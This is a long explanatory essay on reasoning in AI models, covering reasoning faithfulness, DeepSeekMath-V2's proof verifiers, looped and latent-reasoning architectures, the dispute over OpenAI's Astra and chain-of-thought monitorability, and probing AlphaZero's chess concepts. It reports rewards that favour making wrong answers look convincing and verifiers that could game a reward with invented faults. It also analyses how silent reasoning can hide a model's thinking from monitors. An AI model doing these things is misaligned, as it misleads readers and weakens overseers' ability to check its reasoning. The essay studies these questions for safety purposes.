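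Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. Faithfulness usually means something much stronger, that the stated reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. Suppose the solver guesses the right answer to the paint problem, and the translator writes out a calculation ending in $75. The translator counts as faithful, even though the solver used none of those steps.

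This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether $75 is right, because they can check the calculation. But it matters a great deal to someone who reads the reasoning to find out how the solver works, or whether it is doing something its developers wouldn't want. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that legibility lets a reader verify a solution, regardless of how the prover arrived at it.

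The translator also has to write up the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. In training, a translation of a wrong answer gets a penalty if the verifier rates it more convincing than average. But with the four attempts per problem that Kim and Lee used, that penalty is always less than 2, which is the penalty for being less convincing than average. So the reward still favours making a wrong answer look reasonable, and the verifier or the human reader has to catch the mistake.

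### Rewarding rigour in DeepSeekMath-V2

In all these experiments, software could compare the final answer with a known one, but many proofs have no such answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often approve proofs with obvious flaws. So ten months after releasing R1, DeepSeek returned to a learned judge, though this one grades whole proofs instead of single steps.

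The team collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample of a model's attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The team trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its grade, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between the predicted grade and the expert's.

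A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade but justifying it with faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults are real and justify the grade. Adding its score to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's grades less accurate.

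The model that writes the proofs must also grade its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (the verifier's grade) + 0.24 × (how well its own grade matches) × (the quality of its self-critique).

If the self-critique is of perfect quality, a rigorous proof that the model grades as rigorous earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model admits that it failed and nothing if it claims success. A proof with small gaps earns 0.62 if the model grades it correctly, and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

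As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples. To produce them, the team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human graders. DeepSeek had earlier complained that models learn to exploit a judge, and the team responded to this problem by taking on the extra work of retraining the judge.

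DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also solved four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. But the model had far more attempts than any contestant. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to write revised proofs, up to 512 per round for up to 16 rounds.

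These results show that a model can write rigorous proofs in ordinary mathematical prose at a very high level, but not that the demand for rigour made it better at mathematics. Testing that would require training a second copy of the same model with a reward for final answers only, and Shao and colleagues report no such comparison. Even then, the scoring would favour the model trained for rigour, because proof competitions deduct points for gaps. Since these competitions measure rigour itself, there was also less reason to expect that requiring it would lower the model's scores.

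There is better evidence that checking its own work helped the model. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Olympiad, its average score rose as the team let it revise its proofs more times. The proofs it rated highest also scored much higher than its average ones. But the team's own verifier assigned those scores. Each revision also used more computation, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

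Legibility also depends on the checker. Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier much weaker than the prover, and found that one the same size as the prover gave high accuracy but poor legibility. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the same final model writes and checks the proofs, so a proof that passes may still be hard for a weaker reader to follow. The grading scheme does encourage clearer proofs, since a correct proof that skips details gets only 0.5, but Shao and colleagues didn't measure how easily people or smaller models could follow them.

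Later work has looked for a more dependable source of grades. *LeanPRM* trains a verifier that reads only ordinary prose, using step labels from Lean, software that checks formal proofs. Such a verifier could make the missing experiment easier to run. Two copies of one model could train on the same problems, one rewarded for any valid proof and the other only for valid proofs that a much smaller model can check. The difference in how many problems they solve would measure how much requiring legible proofs lowers performance.

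## Reasoning inside the network and the dispute over OpenAI's Astra

Kim and Lee's solver still had to reason in text, even though nobody had to be able to read it. A model can also do more of its reasoning in its internal state without writing it down, which researchers call latent reasoning. If writing out the steps holds a model back, latent reasoning should make it stronger. In September 2026, latent reasoning became the subject of a public dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

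### What a token can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, since 17 yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2^17 = 131,072 options. An internal state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, so a model would need nearly 4,000 tokens to write out an arbitrary state in full.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) argue that squeezing extensive internal computation into a single token at every step seems wasteful. Like Silver and Sutton, they doubt that words are the best medium for all thought, and cite spatial thinking and physical intuition as kinds of reasoning that people struggle to put into words.

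But capacity is only an upper limit, and a model may have very little to pass on. After working out that 17 × 24 = 408, for example, it may need only the number 408 for the next step, and many models have a single token for that. Engineers also routinely round the numbers inside a network to eight bits with little loss of accuracy, so half of those 65,536 bits must add little. One token is not enough when many possibilities are open. Recording which of 20 suspects could still be guilty takes 20 bits, which is more than one token can carry, so the model has to write several.

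The model also keeps its state when it writes a token. Each layer stores some numbers for every token, and the same layer can read them when it processes later tokens. But an ordinary model can't send a result from its last layer back to its first except by writing it down. In a model with 44 layers, the top four can use a result that layer 40 computed at an earlier token, but the first 40 layers never see it unless it is in the text. So having to use words mainly limits the model's serial depth, and storage matters less.

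Reasoning in words has an advantage too, because it removes small errors that would remain if the network passed on its state as raw numbers. Choosing a token rounds the state off to one of 100,000 exact options, much as someone copying a wobbly handwritten 7 still writes a 7.

### Feeding the internal state back as input

Coconut, a method from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao and colleagues, 2024), gives the last layer a direct route back to the first:

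1. The model reads the question and computes an internal state, as usual.
2. Instead of using this state to choose a token, the software feeds the state itself in as the next input.
3. The model passes it through all the layers, which produces a new state, and the software feeds that in as well. This happens a fixed number of times.
4. The model goes back to ordinary text and writes its answer.

If a model with 12 layers takes six of these silent steps, its answer can depend on 7 × 12 = 84 layers of computation in a row.

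Hao and colleagues taught this to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by starting from written solutions. At each stage of training they replaced more of the written steps with silent ones. They compared the result with a GPT-2 that wrote its steps and one that answered immediately:

| Task | No steps | Written steps | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% |
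| ProntoQA (short logical deductions) | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| ProsQA (deductions with many false trails) | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% |

Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning on arithmetic and nearly 20 points higher on ProsQA. A ProsQA question gives a set of interlinked, made-up facts (every wug is a dax, every wug is a lorp, every dax is a fep) and asks which of two categories something belongs to. A model that writes out its steps has to follow one chain of facts at a time. Hao and colleagues found signs that Coconut's internal state kept track of several chains at once.

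This is decent evidence that reasoning in words can hinder a search, but the written reasoner was at a disadvantage because it learned from solutions that go straight to the answer. It got no practice at noticing a dead end and turning back, which R1-Zero learned to do in plain text. The arithmetic test gave the written reasoner an unfair advantage, since it used 25 tokens per problem while Coconut used about eight steps.

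Coconut also needed training on the readable steps it was meant to replace. When the team skipped the gradual replacement and trained it only on questions and answers, it solved 14.4% of the arithmetic problems, slightly fewer than the model that took no steps.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer still writes ordinary tokens, but it gains extra depth by running its internal state through the same layers several times before choosing each one. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. The output of its 22nd and last layer goes back into the first, and the model runs through all 22 again before choosing a token. This gives it a depth of 44 layers with the weights of only 22.

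Looping reduces the memory needed for weights but not the amount of computation. The model does about as much arithmetic as an ordinary one with 44 layers and stores 44 layers' worth of numbers for processing later tokens. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set of these numbers between both passes, which halved the storage but made the model worse.

Geiping and colleagues took looping much further with Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights. It has just eight layers and uses them as follows:

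1. Two layers turn the text so far into an internal representation.
2. The software fills a separate list of numbers, the state, with random values.
3. Four layers combine the representation with the state to produce a new state. The model repeats this step, on average 32 times during training.
4. Two last layers turn the final state into a probability for every possible next token.

With 32 repeats the depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

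An old method for finding square roots helps explain why Huginn can start from random numbers but needs the representation again at every repeat. The method finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing a positive guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Starting from 5, it reaches 1.4142 two rounds later. The first guess hardly affects the result, but every round needs the number 2 because it determines which square root the method finds. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's state likewise follows similar paths from different random starts. For many tokens the state settles on a fixed value, but for others, such as the 3 in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, it keeps circling in a regular orbit.

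Training the full-size model took three attempts. In the first, the internal state became nearly identical for every token, and learning stalled. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous repeat, so 32 repeats worked no better than one.

The final Huginn solved 42.1% of GSM8K problems when its prompt included worked examples. With a single repeat it solved none, so nearly all of that ability came from looping. An ordinary model twice its size, the July 2024 version of OLMo-7B, scored 28.9% after training on more than three times as much text. But on MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, Huginn scored 31.4% and the same OLMo model scored 50.2%. Looping gives a model more time to work things out but no more room to store facts. Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, that measured reasoning and memorisation separately and found that repeating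 layers improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of memorised information almost unchanged.

Huginn's 42.1% also came from combining looping with written reasoning. The prompt included worked examples that showed the model how to write out its steps, and without them it scored 38.1%. Written reasoning was still useful even when the loops gave the model 132 layers of computation per token.

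### What depth and written steps make computable

Suppose someone puts a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups 1,024 times. The obvious way to find the ball is to write down where it is after each swap, which takes 1,024 short steps. A computer with enough parallel parts can do it in ten rounds. In the first round it combines neighbouring swaps into 512 double moves. In the second it combines those into 256, and so on until one move is left.

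A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, and therefore a fixed number of rounds, so it can't follow a long enough list of swaps. This result depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that writing out enough steps removes this limit and lets a transformer solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the problem's length. They later showed that a looped transformer can solve problems like the one with the cups if its number of loops grows with the logarithm of the length.

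With the cups, one extra round is enough to double the number of swaps a model can track. Extra depth helps much less with a problem such as running an arbitrary computer program, where each step depends on the one before and nobody knows a general shortcut, so a model needs roughly as many loops or written steps as the program has steps. These theorems also concern what some choice of weights could compute, and training may never find those weights. They are consistent with latent reasoning helping a lot on some tasks and very little on others, which is roughly what happened with Coconut.

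Google DeepMind's *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. Researchers can calculate it from a model's design. In an ordinary transformer, it stays close to the number of layers however long the text gets, because information moves only upwards, from each layer to the next. This can easily change, as the blogger japhba explains. If a layer can also read its own results from the previous token, the longest path runs across the text as well as up through the layers. With 44 layers and 1,000 tokens, the depth grows from about 44 to about 1,044.

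The number of loops alone therefore does not determine a looped model's depth. Geiping and colleagues point out that if a model keeps only one set of stored numbers for all its loops, the early loops on one token can read what the late loops produced on the previous token. This makes the computation deeper than the loop count suggests.

### Looped models at equal computation

To test what the loops contributed, Geiping's team trained a version of Huginn that went through its middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, this version solved 2.2% of GSM8K problems, while the looped model solved 10.2%. Both had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but the looped model ran 132 layers for each token and the other ran eight. The experiment shows that looping improved Huginn's performance, but not that it is the best use of that much computation, since the team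 could have used the same amount for a much larger model without loops.

Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, raises the same problem. One version has 2.6 billion weights in 48 layers and runs through those layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. Its developers reported results comparable to those of ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights. That is impressive for its size, but four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion.

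In fairer comparisons, looping has a smaller advantage, and only under some conditions. Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) adds a small network that sets how many passes each token gets. According to Raschka, when its developers compared this design with ordinary models at equal training computation, the ordinary model did better at the smallest size. At larger sizes the looped design caught up and often did better, particularly on small training budgets, but several results were very close on the largest budget. Skipping passes on easy tokens also let it train on more text for the same computation, which may explain part of its advantage.

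The most careful comparison is SMELT, from September 2026. SMELT ran the middle half of a model's layers twice and made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation. It then added weights elsewhere, so that the looped and ordinary models matched in computation per token, total weights and storage for earlier tokens. It trained models with up to 54 billion weights and fitted curves to the results. The looped design needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well, which is a saving any developer would want but far from a new kind of intelligence.

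Press reports have given much larger numbers. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that studies have shown savings of 50% to 90% in computing power. A saving that large is easier to get in weights than in computation. Nanbeige has about half as many weights in its layers as an ordinary model of the same depth, but needs just as much computation.

Developers don't use 50 passes partly because of the extra computation. Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, notes that each added pass increases the computation needed at every stage of a language model's life, from its first training to reading a prompt and writing an answer. The benefit of each added pass also shrinks. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay on the dispute, includes a research summary written by the AI model Claude Fable.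 According to this summary, a 2025 study found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of depth, so going from two passes to four helps about as much as going from one to two, and the same gain again takes four more passes. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two because a third pass helped only slightly, slowed training and made it less stable.

Extra passes can also make results worse. According to the same summary, a 2026 study of a model with 318 million weights found that performance with plain looping got worse somewhere between three and six passes and collapsed at nine. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes one cause, latent overthinking, in which noisy updates overwrite correct intermediate results and can even undo a finished solution. Recovering what was lost is difficult in later passes. One would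 expect this weakness in a state that is never rounded off to a word.

To fix this, Liu adds a connection that learns which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to accept. With it, a model with only seven million weights solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving past 20,000 steps. Running many loops can therefore help, at least in a puzzle where a solver can apply the same few rules repeatedly until everything fits. The same design scored 13.6% on the less regular puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, with two attempts allowed.

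Large language models have moved in the opposite direction. Huginn's average of 32 repeats is still the highest in the essay's summary for a model of its size or larger. The summary calls Loopie the largest looped model as of July 2026. Loopie has 20 billion weights, uses two billion of them for each token, and makes two passes, the fewest a looped model can make. Earlier researchers had generally found that, for the same computation, a model with N times the weights beats one with N times the loops. Loopie's developers present their model as overcoming that pattern.

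### What The Information reported and what OpenAI confirmed

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* appeared on September 1, 2026, days before OpenAI released Astra. It reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, writes that the report came from an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who said OpenAI was using recurrent depth, another name for looping. The Information also compared the design to Huginn's, according to the essay on Astra's architecture, and reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

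Developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this ability may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. They thought that if OpenAI made looping normal, other companies would follow and use more of it, until nobody could read any of the reasoning.

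Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the reporting was confused and that he didn't want it to start "a race into unmonitorability". He wrote that OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that the company cared deeply about reading chains of thought, and that this was getting harder for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

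Pachocki did not deny that Astra loops its layers. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the same statement. Kahn's article presents the looping as fact but cites only The Information's report for it. OpenAI has confirmed only a limit on depth, which several designs would fit. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has never published the number), Astra could have 100 layers run twice, 50 run four times, or 200 ordinary layers with no loops. Raschka thinks looping is very likely but also notes that ordinary layers would fit the limit. The essay's author guesses that Astra makes three or four passes, mainly because looped models tend to have fewer distinct layers.

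These designs may differ little in how much a model can work out before it has to write something down. According to the essay, a model that runs 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once. Raschka also objects to the idea that looping hides the chain of thought. He writes that repeating layers adds computation before the next token in the same way that ordinary layers do, and that the model can still write out its reasoning. Kahn describes the final answer as the only readable output of a looped model. That is wrong about Huginn and doesn't fit Astra, which Raschka describes as an ordinary reasoning model in this respect.

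### How reassuring a factor of two is

Pachocki's number rules out the most extreme possibility, a model that does hundreds of times more unwritten reasoning than its predecessors. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text unless it can do more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through words. He counts about 400 such operations in GPT-3, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times without exceeding that limit. A model twice as deep as GPT-4 would be far below it.

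Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks limits of this kind are far too generous. He had been asking experts on circuit complexity, who study what computations of a given depth can do, and they agreed that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much. The five-cup example shows why, since ten rounds are enough for a thousand swaps and 20 are enough for a million.

The essay cites a study that gives rough evidence of what doubling the depth does in practice. The study measured the length of task that language models can complete without written steps, with length defined as the time a person needs for the task. A model needed only 1.3 times as many layers to double that length. Doubling the layers amounts to about 2.6 such increases, so the manageable length would grow about sixfold (2^2.6 ≈ 6). If this relation held for Astra, "within a factor of two" would allow a much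 bigger change in silent reasoning than the phrase suggests. But the essay's author, who worked on the study, warns that the experiments had several confounding factors, and expects repeated layers to add less than new ones would.

Greenblatt's main objection was that the statement describes only Astra's current setting. The number of loops in a looped model might be adjustable, and OpenAI could have trained Astra to use many loops while running it with few. The person running Huginn, for example, chooses how many loops it uses, up to 64. Huginn's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levels off after about eight loops, while arithmetic and programming benefit from more. The essay's summary also mentions a model whose performance became unpredictable when it ran more loops than it had been trained on. In its reply, OpenAI left out the details needed to tell whether Astra's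 loop count can be adjusted and how much raising it would help.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since proposed that companies disclose how much latent reasoning their designs allow, and has described how to calculate a model's opaque serial depth for this purpose. This disclosure would answer Greenblatt better than a layer count would, particularly if it included the maximum number of loops and what each loop can read from earlier tokens.

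Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture, but in his statement Pachocki promised to write about why monitoring was getting harder. OpenAI's November research on that subject, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), found that "some architectural changes" improve a model's reasoning without written steps. So does lower perplexity, meaning that the model is better at predicting ordinary text before any further training. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. These findings support Pachocki's earlier claim that the trend has causes other than architecture, but they also include architecture among the causes of better silent reasoning. The paper's summary doesn't identify the architectural changes or connect them with Astra. On December 5, *Hillclimbing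 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

### Whether looping explains Astra's scores

Raschka reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that mixes logic puzzles with generalisation to new situations, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. If looping produced that jump, it would be by far the best evidence that writing out their reasoning steps had been holding models back.

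The published experiments make this unlikely. When SMELT's developers kept everything else equal, two passes saved at most 18% of training computation. A company can gain much more by using more computers or better data. Raschka thinks Astra's success is mostly due to better training methods and data, and that looping might help a bit.

The areas where Astra improved most also fit his explanation. It improved in nearly every category, but by far the most in three-dimensional graphics and in operating ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI had reportedly bought tens of thousands of Mac computers so that its models could practise using software during reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing tasks. Such practice should improve these skills. Looping, by contrast, has helped smaller models most with multi-step mathematics, and there is no obvious reason why it should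 make a model better at drawing in Paint.

The 18% figure could understate how much looping contributed to Astra's reasoning. SMELT's saving is based on how well a model predicts text on average, which could hide a larger improvement in the few places that need several steps of reasoning. Huginn's biggest gain over its twin was in arithmetic, and the two were much closer on questions that only require recalling facts. To measure looping's contribution, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

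Astra's shorter chains of thought don't settle the dispute either. Astra writes fewer tokens than Sol to reach a given accuracy, as one would expect if it did more of its reasoning without writing it down. But Sol also writes fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from the same family, which needs 80% more to perform about as well. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it writes fewer corrections. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak similarly attributed the decline in monitorability to the models becoming more intelligent and not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo.

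An experiment from August 2026 supports some caution about drawing conclusions from the length of a model's written reasoning. A model called the full-bandwidth transformer writes each token as usual but also passes its final internal state on to the next one, combining ordinary text with something like Coconut's silent reasoning. Raschka reports that a version with a billion weights wrote shorter solutions to competition mathematics problems, with equal or better accuracy. The difference in length disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

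## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can test whether a network contains a particular idea, even though nobody can read its internal state directly. Chess suits these tests because players have been naming its ideas for centuries. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so if researchers find a human idea in its network, AlphaZero can't have copied it from human games.

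### Human concepts inside the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to search the network for human chess concepts. A probe is a simple model that predicts one concept from a network's internal activity. It multiplies each number in that activity by a weight and adds the results. For a numerical concept, such as how freely the pieces can move, the total is the prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player is in check, the probe converts the total into a probability. Training a probe adjusts its weights and leaves AlphaZero unchanged.

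The probes have to be simple, because a powerful probe could work out the concept itself from the positions of the pieces, and its success would not be evidence about AlphaZero. The team also trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights. If a probe did well on the trained network but badly on the other two, AlphaZero's training must have made the concept easier to detect.

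McGrath and colleagues programmed 116 concepts themselves and took others from the formula that Stockfish 8 used to judge positions. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. They repeated this for all 20 layers in the main body of the network and at many points during the network's million training steps.

The probes found many concepts that any club player knows, including whether a player is in check, can capture the enemy queen or could be checkmated on the next move. In many cases they did badly until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. The team also used a few human concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win. The two analyses, together with AlphaZero's choice of openings, give this timeline:

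| Training step | Development |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (whose pieces are worth more) and space begin to help predict AlphaZero's estimate |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to help, but only slightly |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | AlphaZero adopts the common human openings |
| About 32,000 | Many concepts become readable, and king safety, threats and mobility start to matter much more |
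| 128,000 | The values AlphaZero places on the pieces approach those that beginners learn |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, came to a similar view by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated the pieces only crudely. The version from step 32,000 beat it in all 100 games. He thought the main advance by step 64,000 was in evaluating king safety.

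### What the probes could not explain

The probes' predictions were good but imperfect, and some of the errors had a pattern. Among the positions where a probe was furthest from Stockfish's overall score, 12 had predictions that were too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can leave out such exchanges because its search follows them to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network's evaluation of a position seems to include a little lookahead.

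Some concepts became harder to find in AlphaZero's network as it improved. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measures of material and threats were less predictable from the later layers. For most concepts, prediction accuracy stopped rising by about the tenth layer, so the remaining layers were computing either which move to play or something other than the concepts tested. McGrath and colleagues also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using human concepts, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

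Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar decline in a different chess network, with 270 million weights. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". The network may simply discard a concept once it has used it, as someone adding up a bill no longer needs the price of each item once they have the total. A failed probe shows only that a weighted sum can't recover the concept, and because probes measure correlation, even a successful one doesn't show that the network uses the concept to choose moves.

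Even a real pattern in one network may be specific to that network and not hold for chess in general. Experts regard two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening as about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the probabilities each network gave the two replies. Two networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the remaining two gave the other reply 86% and 89%. Anyone who had studied only one of these networks might have concluded that AlphaZero had settled the long-running debate among human players over which reply is better.

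### Searching for ideas that people lack

A probe can find only concepts its designer can already name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find the concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have. They call all human chess knowledge H and all the knowledge encoded in the machine M. Probes cover the overlap between the two, while the study's target was M − H. They give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example from Go.

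They first looked for signs that M − H exists. They fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from its own, and counted how many independent directions it needed to represent each set. If all the internal states in a set lay on a flat sheet, two directions would be enough. In the 19th layer, the human positions needed 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's needed 8,269, about 5% more. The raw boards showed no such gap (730 and 728), so AlphaZero's positions weren't simply more varied. But the network had trained on positions like its own and may just be better at telling them apart, and the extra directions don't necessarily represent useful ideas.

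To find individual concepts, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search preferred with lines it rejected. They assumed that the preferred line usually has more of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space. A direction is a list of weights v, one for each number in the internal state z. The method looks for weights that satisfy

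v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step of the two lines, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. This is the same weighted sum that a probe uses, but here nobody supplies the concept. Of all the weights that meet the conditions, the method picks the ones with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. (It has to exclude the case where all of them are zero, which meets the conditions trivially.)

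Suppose the internal state had only three numbers. Here are two candidate directions and two steps of a made-up game:

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Scores with v = (0, 1, 0) | Scores with v = (0, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 3, 4) | 5 and 3 | −1 and −4 |
| 2 | (1, 4, 3) | (6, 2, 2) | 4 and 2 | −3 and −2 |

Both candidates give the preferred line a higher score at the first step, but only (0, 1, 0) does so at the second. The real states in the 19th layer have 16,384 numbers each, so a huge number of directions fit a single pair of lines. The team narrowed them down by comparing the preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different moves. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they required the preferred line to score lower instead.

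### Filtering the candidates

This procedure produces a direction for almost any position, and many of the directions are useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. An idea that separates the two versions is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training. The candidate directions then had to pass two tests.

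The first was whether another network could learn the concept:

1. The team collected positions in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes.
2. They took an early version of AlphaZero as the student. It had to agree with the final version's choice of move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student to match the final version's moves on some of the prototypes.
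4. They tested it on prototypes it had not seen, and compared it with a student that had trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. With the concepts that remained, a student needed 50 passes through a small set of prototypes to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. So the prototypes were evidently good chess lessons in general, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the particular concept.

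To test for novelty, the team tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 175 out of 10,000 candidates would have passed both tests. The novelty test compares two collections of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it can't rule out that some player has had the same idea but never used it in a recorded game.

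### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, all of them holders of world championship titles. Each took part in three phases:

1. The player solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated.
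3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. The players never saw a label or description of any concept and never learned which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
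| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moves a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moves it two squares further along the same diagonal, where it attacks a knight and provokes Black to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points of material for six by the usual count. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn has advanced, and would be lost if it were still on its original square. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

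Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The way AlphaZero combined such ideas surprised the grandmaster, who called it useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues suspect that people have learned to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero applies them more freely. If so, at least some of its machine-unique concepts are new combinations of old ideas. That may be why grandmasters could learn anything from so few examples.

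### How far to trust the improvement

All four players improved, but the study was very small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to be up or down, at least eight of the ten changes would be upward about 5% of the time. The paper reports that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is hard to reconcile with the paper's counts, because eight rises and two falls in whole puzzles, with a net gain of 11, imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

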